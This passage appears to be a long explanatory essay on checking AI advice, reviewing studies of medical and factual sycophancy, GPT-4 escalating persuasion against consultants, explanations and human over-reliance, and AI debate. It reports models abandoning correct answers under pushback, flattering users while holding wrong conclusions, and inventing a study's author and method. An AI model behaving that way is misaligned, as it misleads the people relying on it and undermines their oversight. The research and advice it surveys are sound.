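The models gave up a correct answer in 6.99% of follow-up challenges. When the false claim came in the first message, 2.53% of responses were sycophantic. The two rates measure different events, so they don't show that a false claim is almost three times as harmful later in a conversation. The 6.99% is a share of correct first answers only, which excludes the roughly 10% that were wrong. The 2.53% is a share of all first-message trials, including questions the models might have got wrong even without the claim, and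 there was no earlier answer to reverse. The wording also differed, since "Is that correct?" is a request to check the claim, while "I don't think that's right" is a statement that the model has made a mistake.

Ping and colleagues analysed the two settings separately for this reason. They also report that SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), which tested three commercial models on the same question collection, found more sycophancy when the claim came first. The order is therefore not a reliable guide. Someone checking a recommendation already has an answer, so the follow-up rate is the relevant one.

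That rate ranged from 0.41% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the trials, including its own, though its verdicts agreed well with those of two people on a sample of about 480. Including the verified answer in the instructions lowered the average only from 7.80% to 6.30%. With both settings combined, the rate was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and no other type of question exceeded 5.5%.

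When users disputed a right answer with a false claim, models gave up the answer to 9.01% of self-described physicians and 5.05% of laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. The odds were also 2.19 times as high for medical students but only 1.23 times as high for experienced nurse practitioners, so stated expertise alone doesn't explain the differences.

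Fake sources raised the sycophancy rate when they appeared in the user's first message but lowered it when they appeared in a follow-up challenge. In the first message, the rate was 1.99% with no source, 2.53% with one and 3.08% with several. In a follow-up challenge, the corresponding rates were 8.69%, 6.63% and 5.67%. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered can use its second turn to examine the user's evidence. In the two models whose reasoning traces they analysed, 24% of the sentences were spent on this after a challenge with fake sources, compared with 18% when the same material was in the first message. However, the challenges that cited sources also expressed stronger disagreement, so tone and evidence changed together. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a higher sycophancy rate when the challenge cited a single fake study (12.55%) than when it cited nothing (7.91%).

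After a challenge, models rarely spent much of their reasoning trace re-examining their earlier answer, but when this took up more than 40% of the sentences, they gave in about 77% of the time. In these trials, a model that visibly reconsidered its answer was usually about to make a mistake, even though reconsidering may look careful. Ping and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its response. They also used consumer health questions with a single right answer, so the finding may not apply to a disputed treatment plan.

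### What holding firm is worth

Suppose that a model's answers are right 85% of the time and that, when challenged, it abandons 7% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The 7% comes from Ping and colleagues, and the other two figures are invented. Their experiment only counted challenges to correct answers, so it couldn't provide a figure for wrong ones.

Out of 10,000 answers, 8,500 are right and 1,500 are wrong. If a user challenges all of them, the model abandons 595 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and keeps 7,905 right answers and 1,200 wrong ones. Therefore, about 87% of the answers it keeps are right (7,905 / 9,105), and about 66% of the answers it abandons were right (595 / 895).

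When the model stands by its answer after a challenge, the user's confidence rises by two percentage points, and the model stands by four out of five of its wrong answers. A changed answer is stronger evidence, but the original is still about twice as likely to be right as wrong. If the user accepts the new answer, she will usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one. She would do better to look the matter up when the model changes its answer.

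In general, if *r* is the yielding rate on right answers and *w* the rate on wrong ones, the odds that the original answer is right multiply by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *w*) when the model holds firm and by *r* / *w* when it yields. The result depends on the gap between the two rates:

| Yields on right answers | Yields on wrong answers (invented) | Right, if the model holds firm | Right, if the model yields |
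|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 85% | 85% |
| 7% | 20% | 87% | 66% |
| 7% | 60% | 93% | 40% |
| 21% | 20% | 85% | 86% |

In the third row, the model abandons wrong answers more often than right ones, so challenging it is worthwhile. The DeepSeek model abandoned 21% of its right answers when challenged by self-described physicians, the figure used in the last row, and about 10% when challenged by laypeople. If it abandons 20% of its wrong answers whoever is asking, a layperson can learn something from its response about whether the answer was right, but a physician who mentions her qualifications learns almost nothing.

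Users rarely know how often their own tool changes right answers and wrong answers when challenged, but an organisation can estimate both rates. It can run the tool on about a hundred past cases with known outcomes, send the same challenge after every answer, and count the changes separately for right and wrong answers.

### Objections with nothing in them

Tran measured how a user's objection affects both right and wrong answers. On 200 trivia questions, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 119 right and 81 wrong. When the user replied only that she thought the answer was wrong, the model lost 71 of its right answers and corrected 12 of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. When she asked it to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure, it lost 5 right answers and corrected none of the wrong ones.

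Answers did move towards whatever answer the user supplied. Stating the correct answer, without any criticism, fixed 57 of the 81 wrong answers, while stating a plausible wrong one made 77 of the 119 right answers wrong. The model's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the user is right. When they disagree, the model will switch to her answer about 70% of the time if she is right and 65% of the time if she is wrong. If she initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, its agreement should raise her confidence from 50% to about 52%.

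The model's agreement was a better sign that a suggestion was correct when the user also said that the first answer was wrong. In that case, the model accepted 65 of 81 correct suggestions and gave up 30 of 119 right answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 was even better at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones, accepting 50 correct suggestions and giving up only 8 right answers. So some models' replies do draw on their own knowledge as well as the user's suggestion, but a user can't tell from the reply whether her model does this. Tran also tested only short factual questions on fairly small models.

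For a small model, an invitation to abstain was far more informative than a challenge. Tran took answers whose correctness had not changed when the question was repeated once, 114 right and 81 wrong, and invited the model to reply ABSTAIN if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the wrong answers, but also on 62% of the right ones, so this filter discards most of the right answers. That left roughly 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which raised the share that were right from 58% to about 90%.

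Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors. Tran had set the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text, so the same question would normally get the same answer. The result is still a reason not to treat repetition as confirmation. A second session with the same model resembles Goldman's second expert who always agrees with the first.

The models usually corrected these errors when given evidence that contained the answer. Tran gave four models one sentence from a document about the question. When the sentence included the correct answer, the models corrected between 67% and 76% of the persistent errors, and when it didn't, between 2% and 12%. Sentences without the answer also led them to change up to 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Pasting in a loosely relevant document and asking the model to reconsider can therefore do more harm than good.

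Newer and larger models change their answers less readily, but an objection without new evidence still sways them. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked each for a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then free to use in the two most popular chat assistants. A simulated patient pushed back for three turns without adding any symptoms. Some simulated patients believed they had a particular disease, which was close to the correct one, unrelated or made up. The models adopted these false beliefs in 23.2% of conversations overall, and in 32.1% when the disease was close to the correct one. Gemma-3-27B accepted a made-up disease half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

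A challenge can do damage even when the model doesn't adopt the patient's belief, because the model can move to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's close but false diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. A patient who disagreed without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more than most of the patients who did name one. A neutral follow-up question changed the leading diagnosis least often in seven of the nine models.

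The 65.0% includes cases where a model abandoned a diagnosis that was already wrong, so accuracy on the exam-style cases is a better measure of the harm. When the patient insisted on a disease close to the correct one, every model's accuracy fell, by 11.3 percentage points for the least affected and 31.9 for Gemma-3-27B, the most affected. The two commercial models each lost about 12 points. Manoranjan and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the results might differ with them on.

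The models usually kept diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence when asked neutral questions, but after bare disagreement, MedGemma-27B dropped 26.7% of them and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5%. The models also rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, so a user who asks "how sure are you?" will learn little from a high number.

### When the model argues back

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by defending a wrong answer more persuasively the more a user questions it. The best-known evidence is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues. Walsh describes the design in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Seventy-two consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified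 the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies when consultants tried to validate its output.

The replies escalated in three stages. When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 restated its recommendation with more statistics and supporting detail. If she pressed further, it apologised, praised her and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After that, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for, which could lead them to override their own expert judgement.

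These findings seem to contradict the medical experiments, in which models gave way too easily, but the tasks were quite different. Ping and colleagues' users stated a definite rival answer to a factual question, and a model could adopt it in a sentence. The consultants were questioning an open-ended recommendation, which a model can always defend with another argument. Both styles can also appear in one reply. GPT-4 told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" and apologised for confusion without changing its recommendation. A user who reads only the tone may think the model has conceded something.

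Downes objects that the study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and that the business case may have no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation isn't obviously a fault. The second objection is more serious. If nobody can say which brand was the right choice, the study can show that GPT-4 argued harder under questioning, but not that it talked people out of correct objections. Walsh also gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. Accounts of the study's size differ too. Stackpole (2026), in Harvard Business Review, gives 244 consultants, and the difference may be because only some of them tried to validate the output.

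A vigorous defence helps a checker only if it is more common for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model can produce five more supporting points in either case, their number is no evidence that the answer is right. There is some reason to be more suspicious of dense factual argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Rand, 2025) reports that methods which made models more persuasive did so by exploiting their ability to deploy information rapidly, and that the same methods made them less accurate. The aim in that research was to change people's political views, and an office assistant has different instructions, but the finding shows that replies containing more factual claims can be less accurate.

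Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives. A neutral style may make a weak argument easier to spot, but it doesn't improve the argument. The researchers also recommend using a second model to criticise the first one's output.

### How to word a challenge

The caseworker from the rent-support example wants to check a language model's advice to reject an application because of £9,000 in savings. Writing that she has fifteen years' experience, thinks the application should succeed, and wonders whether the model is sure would be a poor check. Her experience, her preferred answer and doubt without a reason can each move a model away from a correct answer. The procedure below leaves out all three. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but the experiments support several of its steps.

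1. *Ask neutrally.* She can ask which facts in the file count for and against the recommendation. This gives the model no hint that it has made a mistake.
2. *Leave out rank and preferred answer.* She should still supply missing facts. If the file omits a recent redundancy, she adds it and runs the case again in a new session. The thing to withhold is her opinion of what follows from it.
3. *Ask for the strongest case against the answer.* A fluent model will write one for right and wrong answers alike, so its existence proves nothing. Its value lies in pointing to something she had overlooked. It may help to ask in a new session and describe the rejection as a proposed decision, so that the model has no earlier answer of its own to defend or retract.
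4. *Request evidence that she can look up.* She asks for the page of the file, the section of the regulations or the name of the guideline, and then opens it herself. In one of Ping and colleagues' trials, a model failed to notice that the user's citation was fake and made up an author and a method for the study. Asking the model whether its source is real would not be a check.
5. *Count only new checkable content.* She ignores apologies, praise, restatements, expressions of confidence and the length of the reply, and she ignores a change of answer that comes without a new reason.

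The last step is the hardest to keep to, because a good reply and a bad one can sound the same. These invented replies show how the caseworker might score them:

| What the reply contains | New checkable content | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| An apology and a recommendation to approve | None | Keeps the question open, since the change alone is weak evidence |
| Four more paragraphs on why £9,000 is a substantial sum | None | Gives them no weight |
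| A statement that the limit for this scheme is £6,000, with the section number | One rule | Reads the section |
| A statement that £8,500 of the savings is compensation for an injury, shown on page 4, and that the scheme disregards such payments | One fact and one rule | Opens page 4, then looks for the rule |

Suppose page 4 does show the compensation payment, but the regulations disregard such payments only for the first year and the applicant received hers three years ago. The reply was wrong about the outcome but still led the caseworker to a rule she needed to read. She can now use the date on the bank statement to decide whether the payment counts, whatever the model recommends.

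## Whether people who can ask questions decide better

A well-worded question only helps if the person makes a better decision after reading the reply. The loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues tested this. It asked 306 people recruited online, most with no background in machine learning, to each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided on their own, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time, so each participant saw three wrong recommendations.

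One group saw only the recommendations, and four others could also ask for reasons. The first of these four had a dashboard with five explanation methods. The second had a chat where users picked questions from a menu, and the third had a similar chat that steered users towards the facts behind their own first decision. The fourth could type anything into a chat run by GPT-4, which used the same explanation methods and put the results into words.

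To measure *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong, He and colleagues looked at cases where a participant's first decision differed from the recommendation. They calculated two shares:

- **Correct reliance on the model:** when the participant was wrong at first and the model was right, how often did she switch?
- **Correct self-reliance:** when the participant was right at first and the model was wrong, how often did she keep her own answer?

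| What participants could use | Final accuracy | Correct reliance on the model | Correct self-reliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

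With only the recommendation, participants gave up a correct answer 43% of the time when the model disagreed. With the language-model chat, that rate rose by 46 percentage points, to 89%. The rate of switching to correct advice rose by only 13 points, which could have been due to chance. A useful check should reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of correct advice, but the chat mainly increased acceptance of wrong advice.

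Overall accuracy changed little because modest gains on the more common correct recommendations offset large losses on incorrect ones. The differences in accuracy between the five groups could also have been due to chance. Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting every recommendation, and the language-model group took almost three times as long as the group that couldn't ask questions.

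The participants weren't loan officers, and each person's self-reliance score is based on three cases at most. The researchers added the language-model chat after registering their plan for the study, so comparisons with it are exploratory. Its users had reliably lower self-reliance than dashboard users, but not reliably lower than users of the menu chats.

### The feeling of understanding

Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ reliably between the dashboard and the menu chats. He and colleagues therefore found no support for their hypothesis that the chat would give people a better understanding than the dashboard, although they write in their abstract that it can.

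They also tried a more objective measure, comparing the three facts each participant called most important to her decision with the model's ranking by Shapley values. The language-model group matched the ranking worst. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score badly, but this group's final answers agreed with the model 89% of the time, so disagreement is an unlikely explanation. These participants seem to have followed the model without learning what it relied on.

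He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something works much better than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people had to write out how the devices worked. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar drop among non-technical users of Shapley explanations after testing their understanding.

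In the loan experiment, participants who felt they understood the model better over-relied on it more often. This fits the illusion, but relying on the model could also have caused the feeling of understanding, since someone who has decided to follow a recommendation has a motive to feel that she understands it. Before relying on an explanation, a user can test her understanding by changing one fact in the case, writing down what she expects the model to recommend, and running the model on the changed case. If her prediction is wrong, she has not understood the explanation as well as she thought.

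### Beating a flawed model

People can correct a model's mistakes in the right conditions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people with business experience to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. A model also made predictions, and charts showed how each input, such as temperature or wind speed, affected them. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

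In a practice round, some participants could question a language-model assistant, and the rest had a fixed page of questions and answers. Half the practice cases were ones the rental-prediction model got badly wrong, and participants saw the true figures afterwards. Everyone then predicted rentals for new cases without either kind of help. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The chat group was off by 101 and the help-page group by 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model worked and where it failed.

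The pilot is too small to show that the chat and the help page are equally good. Calculated from the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the chat being about 10 rentals better to about 15 worse. Participants beat the model by only 21 rentals, so an advantage of 10 would matter a lot. Kruschel and colleagues expect that a much larger sample would change little because the effect was small, but the pilot is too imprecise to show that the effect was small. It also had no group without assistance, so participants may have beaten the model entirely because they had practiced with the true figures.

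These participants had advantages that the loan participants didn't. The researchers had told them that the model was imperfect, and its errors conflicted with common sense. They also found out who had been right after each practice case. A caseworker rarely learns the correct answer that quickly, if at all.

### Laypeople and physicians with the same kind of explanation

Professionals may be harder to mislead than the public because they can compare an explanation with what they know. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. In the first, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI model was right about ten images and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also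 saw a heat map of the image, similar images, or a written explanation by a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

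The written explanations had the biggest effect in both directions. They rarely mentioned features that weren't in the image, but they often cited vague signs that were only partly there. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, its explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. That described the mole reasonably well, but a layperson had no way to tell that it was a poor reason for the diagnosis.

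Such explanations are worth having only if the AI is right often enough. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 58% of the time. With this AI, their advantage would disappear if a mistake made on wrong advice did nearly four times the harm of a mistake that right advice prevents, and missing a melanoma could easily be that much more harmful than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

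The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a disease from a single photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's university department, presents this as evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. It quotes him as saying that an expert can judge an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence.

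The physicians' figures support this less strongly than the headline suggests. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI itself was right in about 79%. In many cases, then, the AI named the right diagnosis but the physicians didn't rank it first. They may have resisted bad advice partly because they were reluctant to follow any advice from the AI.

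Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But one of their measures is flawed, because they classified participants as "deferential" if those participants were right only in cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three wrong recommendations. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get all of those cases wrong about three-quarters of the time, and could therefore be classified as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would look more deferential for the same reason.

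With the written explanations, physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. That could help a physician decide when to refer a patient to a specialist, even if her own diagnosis is no better.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2023 study with 116 clinicians, tested a different kind of explanation. The system looks for individual signs of melanoma and diagnoses it if it finds at least two. The explanation lists those signs and outlines where they are in the image. It therefore accurately describes the last step of the decision, and a dermatologist can judge whether each sign is present in the outlined area. The explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's predictions.

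In the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and the improvement did not depend on how experienced they said they were. So explanations can help specialists, at least when each reason points to something they can inspect.

### Distrust is not a check

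Professionals often express doubts about software but don't necessarily act on them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

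In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no reliable difference to their diagnoses. Both the radiologists and the other physicians in the study diagnosed far less accurately when the advice was wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% made the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The study had no group without advice, so part of the difference in accuracy reflects how much the right advice helped. The physicians also couldn't ask questions, but the results still give reason not to judge a check by how sceptical its users sound.

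Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) found the opposite mismatch in Vienna, where an explanation changed how much physicians trusted a system but not how far they followed it. For *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, they had 32 physicians estimate 59 critically ill patients' chances of survival from their records. The physicians then saw a figure from one of two supposed AI systems and could revise their estimate. Both systems gave the same figure for a patient, but one also showed a chart, filled with randomly generated values, of the factors supposedly behind it.

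They measured the influence of the advice as *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

For example, if a physician first estimates 40%, the system gives 70%, and she moves to 50%, the weight is (40 − 50) / (40 − 70), or one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases, physicians didn't move toward the system's recommendation at all, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway. When Laxar and colleagues later asked the physicians how far they had trusted each system, the median was 7 out of 10 with the chart and 4 without it.

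Some physicians questioned individual factors in the chart, which may have cancelled out any extra persuasion. But if physicians had recognised the reasons as meaningless, they should have given the advice much less weight, and on the whole they didn't. They spent a median of two and a half to three and a half minutes per patient, so they had time to examine the reasons. The higher trust they reported is weaker evidence, because they were recalling the systems more than seven months after the last session.

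### What clinicians ask when nobody tells them to

The experiments so far either prompted people to look at explanations or put explanations in front of them. Without prompting, clinicians may not ask for reasons at all. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians think aloud while working through two difficult cases with a language model. The clinicians used the model to look something up, such as a dose or a drug interaction, in 86% of the encounters, and they skimmed the reply in 70%. "I'm skimming until I see the number or the drug name I care about," one said.

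One participant worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud, asked the language model only about dosing, and stopped reading when the dose appeared, although the reply also discussed alternative treatments. Using a model this way is defensible because a dose is easy to check elsewhere, but it means the user doesn't read the model's reasoning.

Rahdari and colleagues gave five of the clinicians more guidance, asking them to write a referral note to a specialist, as they would in ordinary work, and give it to the model. These clinicians engaged with the model's reasoning more deeply. Because so few people took part, and the two parts of the study involved different clinicians, this only weakly suggests that a familiar task works better than an empty text box. Still, an organisation could easily try it.

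The think-aloud method also shows how a recommendation affects someone's reasoning, and in one study a mere mention was enough to make more doctors consider a reasonable option. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, gave 25 doctors training in intensive care four written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One patient had probably received too much fluid. Of the 19 doctors whose AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered them and 9 of those prescribed them. Only one of the six who saw no AI considered them.

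The displays also led doctors to question themselves. One doctor was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, but looked for another plan after the display showed that "pretty much nobody did that" for similar patients. Another disagreed with advice to withhold blood-pressure drugs and, while explaining why, thought of a kidney complication that would justify giving the drugs. The advice was useful because it led the doctor to state a reason that could then be tested.

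But some doctors also came up with new reasons for surprising recommendations and then followed them, so a plausible rationale doesn't have to come from the software. The cases in Sivaraman and colleagues' study had no agreed correct treatment, so nobody can say which of the changed plans were improvements.

#### The department that went back to the scans

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without explanations, which made the radiologists less certain.

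Only the lung department consistently considered the AI's results in its final judgements. Its radiologists worked to relate the tool's findings to what they knew and saw, which the researchers call *AI interrogation practices*. The other two departments didn't do this and in effect left the tool's results out of their decisions.

The lung department's tool couldn't answer questions any better than the other tools could, so the difference came from the radiologists' own work. Their method resembles Dr. Parker's attempt to work out why PE-TER disagreed with her. It takes time, which a department may not allow if it expects its tool to save time. The study describes how the radiologists worked rather than how accurate they were, so "success" here means only that they used the tool thoughtfully.

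### Who should answer first

Asking people to write down their own answer before they see a recommendation isn't enough to stop them from giving way to it. Everyone in the loan experiment answered first, and the language-model group still gave up 89% of the right answers that conflicted with the model's. Recording the first answer does give an auditor something to compare the final decision with.

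Xu and colleagues compared the two orders by having half of their participants diagnose each image before seeing the AI's prediction and showing the other half the prediction from the start. Final accuracy was about the same. More people counted as deferential when they saw the prediction first. Among laypeople, the difference averaged 8 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, it was 19 points. Low skill can't explain this difference as easily, because the researchers assigned the order at random. But they split 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, so 19 points amounts to about four people.

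Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians consult a specially instructed version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers to written cases. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical websites, and 82% after consulting the AI.

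The 3-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher, which weakens the case for answering first. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians had more to gain from following it than resisting it, and the trial doesn't report separately how they handled its mistakes.

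Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first, compared with 631 when the AI did. That difference could also have been due to chance, but after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. At 92 seconds per case, a physician who sees twenty such patients a day would spend about half an hour more.

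In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

On this evidence, answering first is worth the extra minute or so where wrong recommendations do serious harm or where nobody yet knows how often the tool is wrong. If a tool has a strong local record and its mistakes are easy to correct, an organisation could have people answer first in only a random sample of cases. This would take much less time and still show how often people give up right answers.

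### A system that criticises the user's reasoning

Software can comment on the user's recommendation instead of defending its own. In 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a rule-based program for cancer treatment, to critique the doctor's plan instead of presenting one itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a GPT-4 system gave its own analysis of the case, then made a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. Physicians could then discuss the case with it freely.

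Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's response, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. That is a good ratio, though 12 cases in about 150 would be a lot of harm with real patients. The physicians also looked at each case twice, which might have improved some answers even without the AI.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the critique, because both groups had access to it. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary GPT-4 chat. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their design. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so practice may explain part of the difference.

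Free discussion doesn't seem to have been essential either. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 typed nothing beyond what the procedure required, and all 14 still changed an answer after reading the AI's analysis.

The system's diagnoses also weren't reliably independent of the physician's. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers in with the case, and the model had instructions to ignore them at first. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A physician might take this overlap as confirmation even though the model had partly copied her answers, much like Goldman's second expert who reads the first one's note.

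This problem is cheap to avoid:

1. The physician writes down her own answer and keeps it out of the chat.
2. She gives the model only the facts of the case and saves its answer.
3. She then shows it her answer and asks for criticism of both.
4. She checks any new fact or omission against the patient's record before she changes anything.

The sequence adds one message. Nobody has tested it in this exact form, but it keeps the critique and removes the known source of copying. It also gives the physician a written record of both first answers.

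Physicians working with AI shouldn't be expected to outperform the AI alone. Those in this trial did not, and that result is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

### Two recommendations side by side

A second recommendation could alert a user to a mistake in the first without her having to question it. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to request a second opinion from a person,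 they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers check factual claims. People who read a language model's explanation worked faster than people who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. When the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, people relied on it less when it was wrong, but they still did no better than people who used the search engine.

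It therefore makes more sense to offer a second recommendation on request than to show one every time. A loan officer then reads a second one only when she asks for it, perhaps because the first conflicts with her own judgement or because a refusal would be hard to reverse. If she has time for only one extra step, looking up the disputed fact is probably better than asking for a second recommendation, given how well the search engine did.

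### Two advisers arguing opposite sides

A user who reads two written cases has to find the weak points in each alone. In a *debate*, two advisers defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before a person decides. This is meant to help the person spot bad arguments, because an opponent has already pointed out what is wrong with them.

Researchers have mostly tested this with questions about short stories. The advisers can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote, which puts her roughly in the position of someone advised by a specialist. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

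In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used people as advisers. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no arguments.

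*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people were given arguments for two competing answers, followed by a round of counter-arguments. This didn't help them answer the questions. A short exchange of prepared arguments may therefore not be enough, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

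The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it would in practice, because the adviser in the consultancies was wrong half the time, and no hospital would use such an adviser. Suppose, using an invented split, that the 74% in the consultancies came from judges who were right 90% of the time when the adviser was right and 58% of the time when he was wrong. Suppose also that the same judges now use a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that after a debate they are right 84% of the time whether or not the tool was right.

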